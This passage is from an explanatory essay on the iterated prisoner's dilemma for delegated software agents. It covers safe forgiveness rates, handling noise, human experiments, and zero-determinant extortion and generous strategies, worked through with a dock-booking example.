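A counterpart that always defects meets cooperation with probability q in each round, so it averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than mutual cooperation if

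qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, which means q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Here that is 2/4 = 1/2. This limit stops the counterpart from giving up on cooperation altogether and living off the generous agent's forgiveness.

A safe forgiveness rate has to satisfy both conditions, so it can be at most 1/3, the smaller of the two limits. With the other payoffs unchanged, constant defection sets the tighter limit only when P, the payoff for mutual defection, is above 2, which makes mutual defection nearly as good as cooperation. Llama 3.3, one of the language models that Pal and colleagues tested, forgave an unprovoked defection 13 times in 50 (26%), a little below the limit.

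A developer should keep q, the chance of forgiving a defection, somewhat under 1/3. If the dock arrangement has a 2% chance of ending each week, the limit falls to about 0.32, because the arrangement may end before the punishment comes. Errors lower the limit further, since they sometimes turn an intended punishment into cooperation. Even a safe rate of generosity reduces the agent's payoff against a hostile counterpart. With q = 1/3, an agent averages 0.67 against constant defection, compared with about 1 for tit for tat.

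Rules with longer memories can avoid some of this trade-off. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a strategy that looks back two rounds. According to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, this strategy recovers efficiently from wrong moves without being open to exploitation. But the proposal assumes that players always perceive their payoffs correctly, so its guarantee doesn't cover an agent that misreads what happened. Generous zero-determinant strategies forgive at different rates depending on whether only the other player defected (CD) or both players did (DD).

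### Which repair wins depends on the company

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the best-known case for win-stay lose-shift in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies evolving through mutation and selection, and win-stay lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. They argued that it succeeded because it corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading and attracting defectors.

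*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, ecological simulations and theory, and found that win-stay lose-shift is not robust. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat was even better when they had.

The two results probably differ because the populations differ. Evolution can remove the constant defectors before win-stay lose-shift takes over, so the strategy's weakness against them hardly matters. Discover described a similar sequence in Nowak and Sigmund's work on generosity, where generous players needed help from less generous ones, which later disappeared. A delegated agent can't wait for defectors to die out and has to deal with whichever agents it meets, which favours the two versions of tit for tat.

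How much an agent knows about errors also matters. The noisy category of a 2005 competition had 165 programs, matches of 200 rounds and a 10% chance that any move would flip. Programs couldn't tell when noise had changed their own moves, so contrition was of little use. Tit for tat came 33rd, averaging 388.2 points a match, and tit for two tats came 30th with 388.4.

Au and Nau's program came third with 408.0, behind two programs that had been given points by colluding partners. It tries to detect whether a defection was an accident. It starts by modeling the counterpart as a tit-for-tat player, then looks for regularities in its moves, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. If a move breaks an established pattern, the program keeps acting as if the pattern held and counts further violations. If the counterpart returns to the pattern, the program resets the count to zero and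 treats the deviation as noise. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program treats the counterpart as having changed and adapts.

The delay loses a few points when the change is real, but it avoids many feuds. Against the 105 programs that didn't collude, Au and Nau's program reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, while tit for tat reached it in only 33%. Tit for two tats reached it in 55%, but its counterparts exploited it in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for Au and Nau's program. A version of the program also came 15th of 272 strategies in Knight and colleagues' error-free tournament, so the delay was not a serious handicap there.

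### What people do when moves can fail

People also become more patient when they know that moves can go wrong. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. In the main sessions, each intended move had a 1 in 8 chance of flipping to the opposite move. The computer told subjects when their own move had flipped, but not when their partner's had.

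Subjects who cooperated paid a cost to give their partner a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large. They cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest ratio, where constant defection was the only equilibrium, and 49–61% of the time at the other three. The researchers also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at four times the cost. The results below come from the last four games of each session.

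| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Even a small error rate made subjects much slower to retaliate, and overall cooperation didn't fall. At an error rate of 1 in 8, cooperation did fall, but subjects were still more lenient than they were without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

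Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies the subjects were using. They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium, and tit for tat was fairly rare. Most of the cooperative subjects waited for two or three defections before they retaliated. Some then punished for a round or two, while others never cooperated again. In the three settings where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication of the study, which succeeded.

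In games of this form both limits on q equal 1 − c/b, where c is the cost and b the benefit, so when b/c is 2, a memory-one agent can safely forgive at most half of defections. The subjects who played at that ratio forgave 63% of first defections. They could safely be more lenient because they forgave the second and third less readily and soon stopped cooperating with a counterpart that kept defecting. An agent that keeps a log can do the same, and it should probably be most forgiving of the first defection.

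### Defections disguised as errors

Leniency gives a counterpart a reason to fake accidents. Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects reported that they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partners would mistake the defection for an error. The researchers included this strategy among the 20 they considered, but the estimated share of subjects using it was not significantly above zero. That is only mildly reassuring, since their method could miss strategies that fewer than 5% of subjects used. Their games also lasted only about eight rounds, which left little time to perfect a deception, whereas a software agent could practise against a known rule thousands of times.

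An exploitative counterpart facing tit for two tats would soon discover Tester's strategy of defecting every other round, which earns an average of 4 and leaves the victim with 1.5. In Fudenberg and colleagues' simulations, alternating beat cooperation against tit for two tats at every ratio of benefit to cost. Au and Nau's program catches a strict alternator because the violations add up. But one return to the pattern clears the count, so a counterpart that defected every third round could keep the count from ever reaching four.

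Generous tit for tat is harder to fool because it forgives with the same probability, q, whatever the counterpart's motives appear to be. As long as q is below 1/3, the counterpart loses more on average than it gains from each deliberate defection, even one that looks like an accident. At exactly 1/3, the counterpart breaks even, but the generous agent's principal still loses an average of 1.67 points per defection, which is another reason to keep q below 1/3.

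To be more lenient than this, an agent needs a record that doesn't reset. Suppose the furniture maker's agent knows that timeouts spoil about 2% of booking requests. In 50 weeks it should see one padded request from an honest printer, and the chance of seeing four or more is under 2%. It could therefore overlook three in any 50-week period and retaliate against the fourth. A printer that pads on purpose once or twice a year would go unpunished, but the furniture maker would lose at most 9 points out of about 150 to the three overlooked requests. Au and Nau likewise suggest that statistical tests would improve on their simple count. The agent can also check the direction of the errors, because real faults should sometimes produce requests that are too small.

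An explanation can help, but only if something backs it up. Au and Nau retell a First World War story from Axelrod, in which a salvo landed while British and German infantry were observing an informal truce. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's past behaviour. Any agent can easily say that its request timed out, and a dishonest one will, so the booking system's log is better evidence. If both agents can read the log, it also clears up misread moves, which an apology can't settle when each side sincerely blames the other.

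When nobody can verify the excuse, the furniture maker's agent can accept it on condition that the printer's agent makes up for the error. In contrite tit for tat, the player who erred does this by cooperating through one round of punishment. The printer then gets 5 one week and 0 the next, when honest booking would have earned 6 in total, so a false excuse loses a point each time, provided the relationship is likely enough to continue. Direct compensation wastes fewer points, if the agents can arrange it. If the printer gives up hours worth 3 points to the furniture maker after the error, the furniture maker is back at 3 and the printer keeps 2, so the printer gains nothing by lying.

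## Extortion and the theory of zero-determinant strategies

Over a long relationship, tit for tat keeps the two principals' average payoffs equal, whatever the counterpart does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that this is a special case. By choosing the right probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, an agent can impose a linear relation between the two long-run averages that the counterpart cannot break. The relation can be very unequal, as it is when the agent is extortionate. According to Press and Dyson, researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair share.

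### How two strategies produce long-run averages

Let p₁ to p₄ be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, and q₁ to q₄ the counterpart's, listed from its own side. The chances of moving from one outcome to the next form a table M with four rows and four columns. The row for CD, for example, is

p₂q₃, p₂(1 − q₃), (1 − p₂)q₃, (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃),

with q₃ because the counterpart saw DC. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, meaning that the chances for the next round depend only on the present one.

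If play continues long enough, the share of rounds with each outcome normally settles down. The four shares v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the chain's stationary distribution. One more round leaves them unchanged, so vM = v. The average payoffs follow directly:

- the agent averages A = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄
- the counterpart averages B = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄.

The shares depend on both strategies, but each player still has some control alone. Press and Dyson showed this by rewriting the averages in a form that separates the two players' contributions.

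### The column that one player controls

The theory relies on the determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. Adding one column to another doesn't change the determinant, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another.

Subtracting 1 from each of the four diagonal entries of M gives a new table, and the condition vM = v means that v times this table is zero. By a standard result in linear algebra, the four shares in v are then proportional to four smaller determinants, taken with alternating signs, each formed from the new table's first three columns with one row left out. Calculating a four-by-four determinant along its last column uses the same four numbers. So if we replace the new table's last column with any four values f₁ to f₄, its determinant is proportional to v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄, which is the long-run average of f. If those values are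 a player's payoffs, dividing this determinant by the one with four ones in the last column gives that player's average payoff.

Now add the first column to the second and to the third. In the CD row, the second entry becomes p₂q₃ + p₂(1 − q₃) − 1 = p₂ − 1, and the counterpart's probability cancels. The same happens in every row:

| Last outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
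| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The agent alone controls column 2. Suppose it wants to enforce αA + βB + γ = 0. For each of the four outcomes, it calculates α times its own payoff plus β times the counterpart's payoff plus γ, and puts the results in column 4. If it chooses its probabilities so that column 2 is a multiple of column 4, the determinant is zero, so the long-run average of the combination is also zero, whatever the counterpart's probabilities are. This is why such a strategy is called a zero-determinant strategy.

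*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) reaches the same result without determinants, using an argument that is easier to remember. Column 2 lists how much the agent's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After CC the agent has just cooperated, so the probability goes from 1 to p₁. After DC it has just defected, so the probability goes from 0 to p₃. Over many rounds these changes must average to zero, because a probability cannot rise or fall forever. If the agent makes each change proportional to some combination of the payoffs, that combination must also average to zero.

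This argument holds for any counterpart, including one that remembers every past round or changes its plan each week. Press and Dyson also prove that, against a memory-one agent, any long-memory strategy does exactly as well as some memory-one strategy. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) show in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that the controlling player doesn't need longer memory either, because any relation a more elaborate strategy can enforce can also be enforced using information from only the previous round.

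### Building a strategy with factor 3

An extortionate agent with factor 3 wants A − 1 = 3(B − 1). The table works out its four probabilities.

| Outcome | Agent's gain above 1 | Counterpart's gain above 1 | Agent's gain minus 3 × counterpart's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
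| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The division is necessary because a probability cannot change by 13. Any divisor of 13 or more works, and Press and Dyson use 26. A larger divisor makes the agent slower to change its move but leaves the ratio the same. The Extort-2 strategy from the 2012 tournament comes from the same recipe with factor 2 and divisor 18.

The resulting behaviour doesn't look especially aggressive. After mutual cooperation, the agent cooperates again about 85% of the time. It forgives half of its counterpart's unprovoked defections, which is more than the safe limit of one third for generous tit for tat. After exploiting a cooperator, it goes back to cooperating about a quarter of the time. Its only fixed rule is never to cooperate after mutual defection, so the counterpart always has to cooperate first.

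Being tough is not enough to make a strategy extortionate. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition demands a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every extortionate strategy has p₄ = 0 and

3(1 − p₁) = 2(1 − p₂ − p₃).

Anyone who can read an agent's four probabilities can check this in a minute, but it is much harder to detect from a short record of moves.

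### What it earns

Suppose the counterpart always cooperates. The only possible outcomes are then CC and DC. The agent stops cooperating after 4/26 of the rounds in which it cooperated, and starts again after 7/26 of those in which it defected. If x is the share of rounds in which it cooperates, the two flows must balance:

4x = 7(1 − x), so x = 7/11.

The agent averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The counterpart averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11, which is the expected three-to-one ratio.

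Against other counterparts, the averages differ but the ratio doesn't.

| Counterpart | Extortionate agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of the extortionate agent | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The result against tit for tat follows because the extortionate agent enforces A − 1 = 3(B − 1), tit for tat enforces A = B, and only A = B = 1 satisfies both. Once both players defect in the same round, the extortionate agent never cooperates first and tit for tat copies it, so they defect forever. If the extortionate agent opens with defection and tit for tat with cooperation, they reach mutual defection after about three rounds on average. By then the extortionate agent has earned 7.5 points more than it would have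 from mutual defection throughout, and tit for tat has earned 2.5 more. Neither adds to that gain afterward.

When two copies of the extortionate strategy play each other, each is set to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gains are zero. If both open with defection, they never cooperate.

The theorem therefore fixes the ratio between the gains but not their size, so a player guaranteed three times its opponent's gain still gains nothing if the opponent gains nothing. The word "dominate" in the paper's title suggests a stronger result. Shulman (2012) wrote an explanation of the result, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, partly out of annoyance at the hype and misinterpretation surrounding it.

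What makes extortion tempting is the incentive it creates. Since the two averages rise and fall together, a counterpart that wants more for itself can get it only by giving the extortionate agent even more. Its best reply is to cooperate every time. A greedier factor raises the agent's best result slowly while weakening this incentive:

| Factor | Agent's best average | Counterpart's best average |
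|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Without limit | 4.33 | 1 |

At the bottom of the table, the counterpart gets 1 whether it cooperates or not, so it has no reason to cooperate. In practice, people and learning programs may not give in to extortion. Many people, for example, would rather lose money than accept an unfair split.

### Strategies that fix the counterpart's score

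An agent can also leave its own payoff out of the relation and set the counterpart's average payoff. Game theorists call such strategies equalisers. Ueda credits them to a 1997 paper by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, so some zero-determinant strategies were known before Press and Dyson. One of Ueda's examples cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 and holds the counterpart's average at 2, so a counterpart that always cooperates gets the same average as one that always defects.

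With other probabilities, the agent can choose any level from 1 to 3. It can also change the level slowly over time. Press and Dyson suggest using this to reward a learning counterpart for any behaviour the agent likes, such as an arbitrary pattern in the counterpart's last 1,000 moves.

Fixing the counterpart's score does little for the agent's own principal. With Ueda's equaliser, the principal averages 3.67 if the counterpart always cooperates and 0.75 if it always defects, and the counterpart has no reason to prefer one to the other. The agent cannot fix its own principal's score instead. Press and Dyson tried the same calculation for that case, and the only valid solution was an agent that repeats its opening move forever, which does not fix the principal's score.

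Press and Dyson describe one constructive use. Two players who both know the theory could agree that each will hold the other's average payoff at 3, for example by cooperating with probabilities 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. Neither could then gain by defecting, since neither can affect its own average. But each principal's payoff would depend entirely on the other side keeping the agreement, so an agent should want some way to verify that the other side is keeping it.

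### Fair and generous strategies

With factor 1, the two averages are equal. The recipe with divisor 5 then gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit for tat.

Equal payoffs are less obviously fair when the principals are in different positions. Dimou and McAvoy analyse a game in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to one player and 2 to the other. The player with less to gain can force equal payoffs if the continuation probability δ is at least 3/4, but the other player cannot. A relation that keeps the gains in their natural proportion of one to two can be enforced only if the game never ends. The developer of an agent that equalises payoffs in such a game should at least know that the agent is redistributing gains between the principals.

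Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study the strategies at the other end of the family. An extortionate strategy measures both averages from P = 1. A generous one measures them from R = 3, so with factor 2 it enforces

A − 3 = 2(B − 3).

If the counterpart scores 0.5 below the mutual-cooperation payoff, the generous agent scores 1 below it. (Stewart and Plotkin write the factor as its inverse, 1/2.) With divisor 8, the recipe gives probabilities of 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, which define ZDGTFT-2, the winner of the 2012 tournament.

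The starting point matters so much because it is the payoff that two agents of the same type end up with when they play each other. Two extortionate agents get 1 each, and two generous agents get 3 each. Tit for tat, which enforces equal payoffs, gets 1 with any extortionate agent and 3 with any generous one.

A generous agent earns less than a hostile counterpart. Against constant defection, ZDGTFT-2 averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89, while tit for tat would hold both to about 1. Against the factor-3 extortionate agent, ZDGTFT-2 averages 1.4 and its counterpart 2.2. In both cases the counterpart would earn 3 by cooperating fully, so a self-interested counterpart still has an incentive to cooperate.

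With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit for tat doesn't belong to this exact family because it forgives at the same rate after CD and DD, but it still accepts the larger shortfall.

### What a finite relationship allows

Press and Dyson's relation applies to average payoffs over an endless game. If the game may end after any round, the early rounds still affect those averages, so the opening move becomes part of the strategy. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, prove that an extortionate agent must then open with defection and a generous one with cooperation.

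Dividing the extortionate strategy's original probabilities by δ gives the correct ones. At the loading dock, where δ is 0.98, the factor-3 strategy's probabilities become 0.863, 0.510, 0.275 and 0. Against a printer that always books honestly, this strategy earns the furniture maker about 186 points over an expected 50 weeks, while the printer earns 95. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 150.

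Not every factor is available in every relationship. With the usual payoffs, Dimou and McAvoy's formula for the minimum continuation probability simplifies to

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1),

where χ is the factor. The same threshold applies to extortionate and generous strategies.

| Relation | Minimum δ | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the counterpart's score | 0.50 | 2 |
| Factor 3 | 0.69 | 3.25 |
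| Factor 2 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| Factor 1.1 | 0.96 | 27 |
| Equal payoffs | 1 | No end |

In a short relationship, the agent can enforce harsh extortion factors but not mild ones. It enforces its relation by correcting imbalances in later rounds. When the factor is close to 1, rounds of mutual cooperation or mutual defection barely affect the balance, so a round in which one side exploits the other can be offset only by a round with the roles reversed. The relationship may end before that happens. At the dock, the smallest factor the agent can enforce exactly is about 1.05.

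Exactness may not matter much in practice, though. Tit for tat cannot guarantee equal payoffs in a finite relationship, but it finishes at most 5 points behind, out of about 150 at the dock. Ueda proves a similar guarantee for every zero-determinant strategy when rounds count equally. After any number of rounds, the expected total deviation from the intended relation stays below a constant. For the factor-3 strategy, this constant is 26 points, the divisor in the recipe, which is a lot over ten rounds but negligible over a thousand. A smaller divisor tightens the guarantee but makes behaviour swing more.

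### Errors and hidden payoffs

The agent's mistakes also limit its control. The counterpart's slips don't affect the relation, which holds whatever the counterpart does. But exact extortion requires the agent never to cooperate after mutual defection, and an agent whose moves sometimes flip will occasionally cooperate there. Exact generosity fails similarly, because it requires the agent never to defect after mutual cooperation. Misreading the counterpart's moves causes the same problem, because the agent then mistakes one outcome for another.

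Errors do little damage if they are rare and the agent knows their rate. Suppose each of its moves has a 1% chance of flipping. With the same divisor of 26, it can still enforce a three-to-one ratio, but it has to measure gains from 1.13 instead of 1. Two such agents would therefore get 1.13 each. If the agent instead misreads 1% of its counterpart's moves, it can measure gains from as low as 1.04. Equalisers are easier to adapt, because they can enforce most levels between 1 and 3 without setting any probability to exactly 0 or 1.

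A deeper difficulty is that the agent has to know both players' payoffs. Suppose the furniture maker's agent uses the factor-3 strategy and assumes that successful padding is worth 5 to the printer, when it is worth 4. If the printer's agent plays win-stay lose-shift, the actual ratio of gains is 5.6 to 1. An agent could be far more extortionate than its developer intended because it overestimated the other side's payoff.

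In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) model a player who incurs an internal cost when its move conflicts with an attitude hidden from the other player, for instance when it cooperates while inclined to defect. They prove that no strategy can enforce an exact linear relation in this setting. A player can still enforce an inequality, such as keeping the counterpart's average payoff below some level, if the cost of unwilling cooperation differs enough from the cost of unwilling defection. It is unclear whether AI agents have similar costs, but their principals certainly have costs that the other side cannot see.

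Payoffs may also change from week to week. Nakamura and Ueda (2026), in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, analyse two players whose payoffs alternate between two tables. They find that a strategy guaranteeing equal payoffs may not exist and that tit for tat may fail to provide one. Suppose padding against an honest request is worth 6 to the printer and 4 to the furniture maker in even weeks, and the reverse in odd weeks. The printer's agent pads in an even week and the odd week after it, books honestly for two weeks, and repeats. The furniture maker's agent, playing tit for tat, retaliates for the second padded request in the following even week, when retaliation is worth only 4. The printer averages 2.5 and the furniture maker 2, so tit for tat no longer keeps their payoffs equal. It still discourages this cycle, because the printer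 would have done better by cooperating.

### Extortion, threats and hard bargaining

Unlike an extortioner in the ordinary sense, who backs a demand with a threat, a zero-determinant extortioner makes no demand. Its counterpart doesn't have to understand or believe anything, so the strategy can work even on a simple learning program that drifts towards whatever raises its score. A threat works by being believed, and nobody has to carry it out if it succeeds. If the printer's agent stops padding because the furniture maker's agent has threatened to leave the dock, the furniture maker stays. The extortionate agent, however, keeps defecting even when its counterpart complies completely, and defects in 4 of every 11 rounds against an unconditional cooperator.

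Extortion in the mathematical sense cannot push the counterpart's average payoff below 1, the payoff for mutual defection, whereas blackmail typically leaves its victim worse off than if the blackmailer had never appeared. If the counterpart averaged less than 1, the enforced relation would put the agent below 1 as well, which is impossible because the two payoffs in every round add up to at least 2. The unfairness is in how the gains from cooperation are divided. An agent that always defects is harsher, since it leaves an unconditional cooperator with 0, but it isn't extortionate by this definition.

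Hard bargaining can also produce this split. In the used bicycle example, the seller would accept €100 and the buyer would pay €160. At a price of €145, the seller gains €45 and the buyer €15, a ratio of three to one. But the buyer knows the price, agrees to it, and can walk away without losing anything. The buyer can also change the ratio by holding out for a lower price. At €130, each would gain €30. A rule against extortionate strategies would therefore not limit how hard an agent may press on price, and a rule against threats would not cover an agent that follows the four probabilities above.

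Press and Dyson point out that once the counterpart works out what the strategy is doing, the dilemma turns into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse, with refusal hurting both. The counterpart might defect for a while, hoping the extortioner will settle for a lower extortion factor. This is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not revise it. A principal who delegates to an agent with a fixed disposition has done much the same thing, and may have issued an ultimatum without knowing it.

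## How extortion and generosity fare when counterparts resist, learn or copy

An extortionate agent with factor 3 does well against an unconditional cooperator and badly against tit for tat, so its earnings depend on how many of each it meets. Suppose a share a of counterparts cooperate unconditionally, the rest play tit for tat, and every relationship is long. A reciprocal agent averages 3 with all of them. The extortionate agent averages 41/11 (about 3.73) with the cooperators and 1 with the tit-for-tat players, so it earns more than the reciprocal agent if

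(41/11)a + (1 − a) > 3, which means a > 11/15, or about 73%.

Changing the extortion factor doesn't lower the threshold much. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) restates Press and Dyson's formula for the extortioner's best average, (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ), where χ is the factor. This puts the threshold at (2 + 3χ)/(5χ), which is 80% for factor 2, 68% for factor 5 and never below 60%. The threshold falls further, to about 35% for the factor-3 agent, if the tit-for-tat players let one defection in three pass, because the agent then averages 2.62 with them.

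In the original field, constant defection always does at least as well as extortion, because it earns 5 from each unconditional cooperator and, like extortion, 1 from each tit-for-tat player. Extortion makes sense only if some counterparts adapt, because a learner has a reason to cooperate with an extortioner but not with a constant defector.

Suppose 30% of counterparts cooperate unconditionally, 20% play tit for tat and 50% are learners. The table shows each disposition's payoff once the learners' behavior has stabilized.

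| What the learners end up doing | Reciprocal agent | Extortionate agent | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever pays them most | 3 | 3.18 | 2.20 |
| Playing tit for tat | 3 | 1.82 | 2.20 |

Extortion is the best of the three strategies against learners who care only about their own score, and the worst against learners who insist on equal treatment.

### People who hold out

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond. They had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each against one of four programs. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in units of ten euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer.

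| Program | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Program's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity (factor 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity (factor 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 2.37 |

Only the extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People also scored higher against the generous programs, averaging about 2.80 against strong generosity and 1.28 against strong extortion.

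The strongly extortionate program is the same factor-3 strategy as before, with a divisor of 13 instead of 26, so it would have scored 3.73 against a fully cooperative counterpart. But people cooperated with the extortionate programs in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, while only one of the 30 facing generosity never did.

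Money doesn't explain the difference, because people had slightly more to gain by cooperating with the extortioner. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would have raised a person's average payoff by 0.91 against strong extortion and by 0.77 against strong generosity. Hilbe and colleagues describe the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. When people cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9.

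Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students simply had too little time to learn which choices earned them the most, because the generous programs were just as hard to work out, and more than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, also casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapted. But some of the effect can be explained without a wish to punish. People cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Someone who merely copies the program's last move will get stuck in mutual defection if the program opens with defection and never cooperates first.

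How much people resist extortion may also depend on who they think they are playing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), subjects were told that their opponent was a computer program, and they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. An AI agent that openly identifies itself as software may therefore meet less resistance, which is a problem for anyone relying on human fairness to restrain such agents.

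The success of extortion also depends on power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace one of their partners. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. A buyer's agent with many suppliers has similar power, but the furniture maker's agent, which has only one dock, does not. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort in several settings but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other settings, their attempts ended cooperation.

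The way a principal measures success can encourage extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which players could win a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Extortionate players outscored their partners, but before the bonus was added they earned less than generous players did in sessions without one, so extortion was more profitable only with the bonus. They also didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. A developer that trains an agent to beat its counterparts, instead of to earn points, creates much the same incentive.

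Users may even ask for agents that extort others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to contribute towards a shared target, and voters favoured those who contributed little and got the other groups to make up the shortfall.

### Programs that learn

Press and Dyson's claim that the best response to extortion is to give in concerns what they call an evolutionary player. This player keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score, without any theory of what its opponent is doing. Suppose the printer's agent learns in a very simple way. It cooperates with the same probability every week, occasionally tries a slightly higher or lower probability, and keeps whichever earns more. Against the factor-3 agent, it would find these averages:

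| Printer's cooperation rate | Printer's average | Furniture maker's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each increase raises the printer's own average, so the learner ends up cooperating every week.

The furniture maker doesn't reach the 3 points of mutual cooperation until the printer cooperates two thirds of the time, and learning can be slow. Suppose the printer's agent would have cooperated with a reciprocal agent from the start, but against an extortionate one it spends some weeks in mutual defection before it starts cooperating every time. During those weeks, the furniture maker scores 2 points a week less than it would have with a reciprocal agent, and afterwards it scores 0.73 more. Over 50 weeks, extortion earns a higher total only if the printer's agent starts cooperating within about 13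 weeks.

Tit for tat gives this learner a stronger reason to cooperate than extortion does. As the learner's cooperation rate rises from 0% to 100%, its average payoff rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 2 compared with 0.91 under extortion. An agent therefore doesn't need extortion to teach a simple learner to cooperate, and using it only changes who gets most of the benefit.

The argument also assumes that the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed while its counterpart adapts. Chen and Fu (2023) reverse these roles in *Outlearning extortioners*. They look for fixed strategies, which they call "unbending", that reduce an extortioner's average payoff whenever it raises its factor. Against these strategies, an extortioner maximises its payoff by lowering its factor towards 1, at which the split is equal.

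Generous zero-determinant strategies are one example. ZDGTFT-2, the winner of the 2012 tournament, enforces B − 3 = 2(A − 3), where B is its own average and A is the extortioner's. The extortioner enforces A − 1 = χ(B − 1). Only one pair of averages satisfies both equations, and it gives the extortioner

A = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Extortioner's factor | Extortioner's average | ZDGTFT-2's average |
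|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
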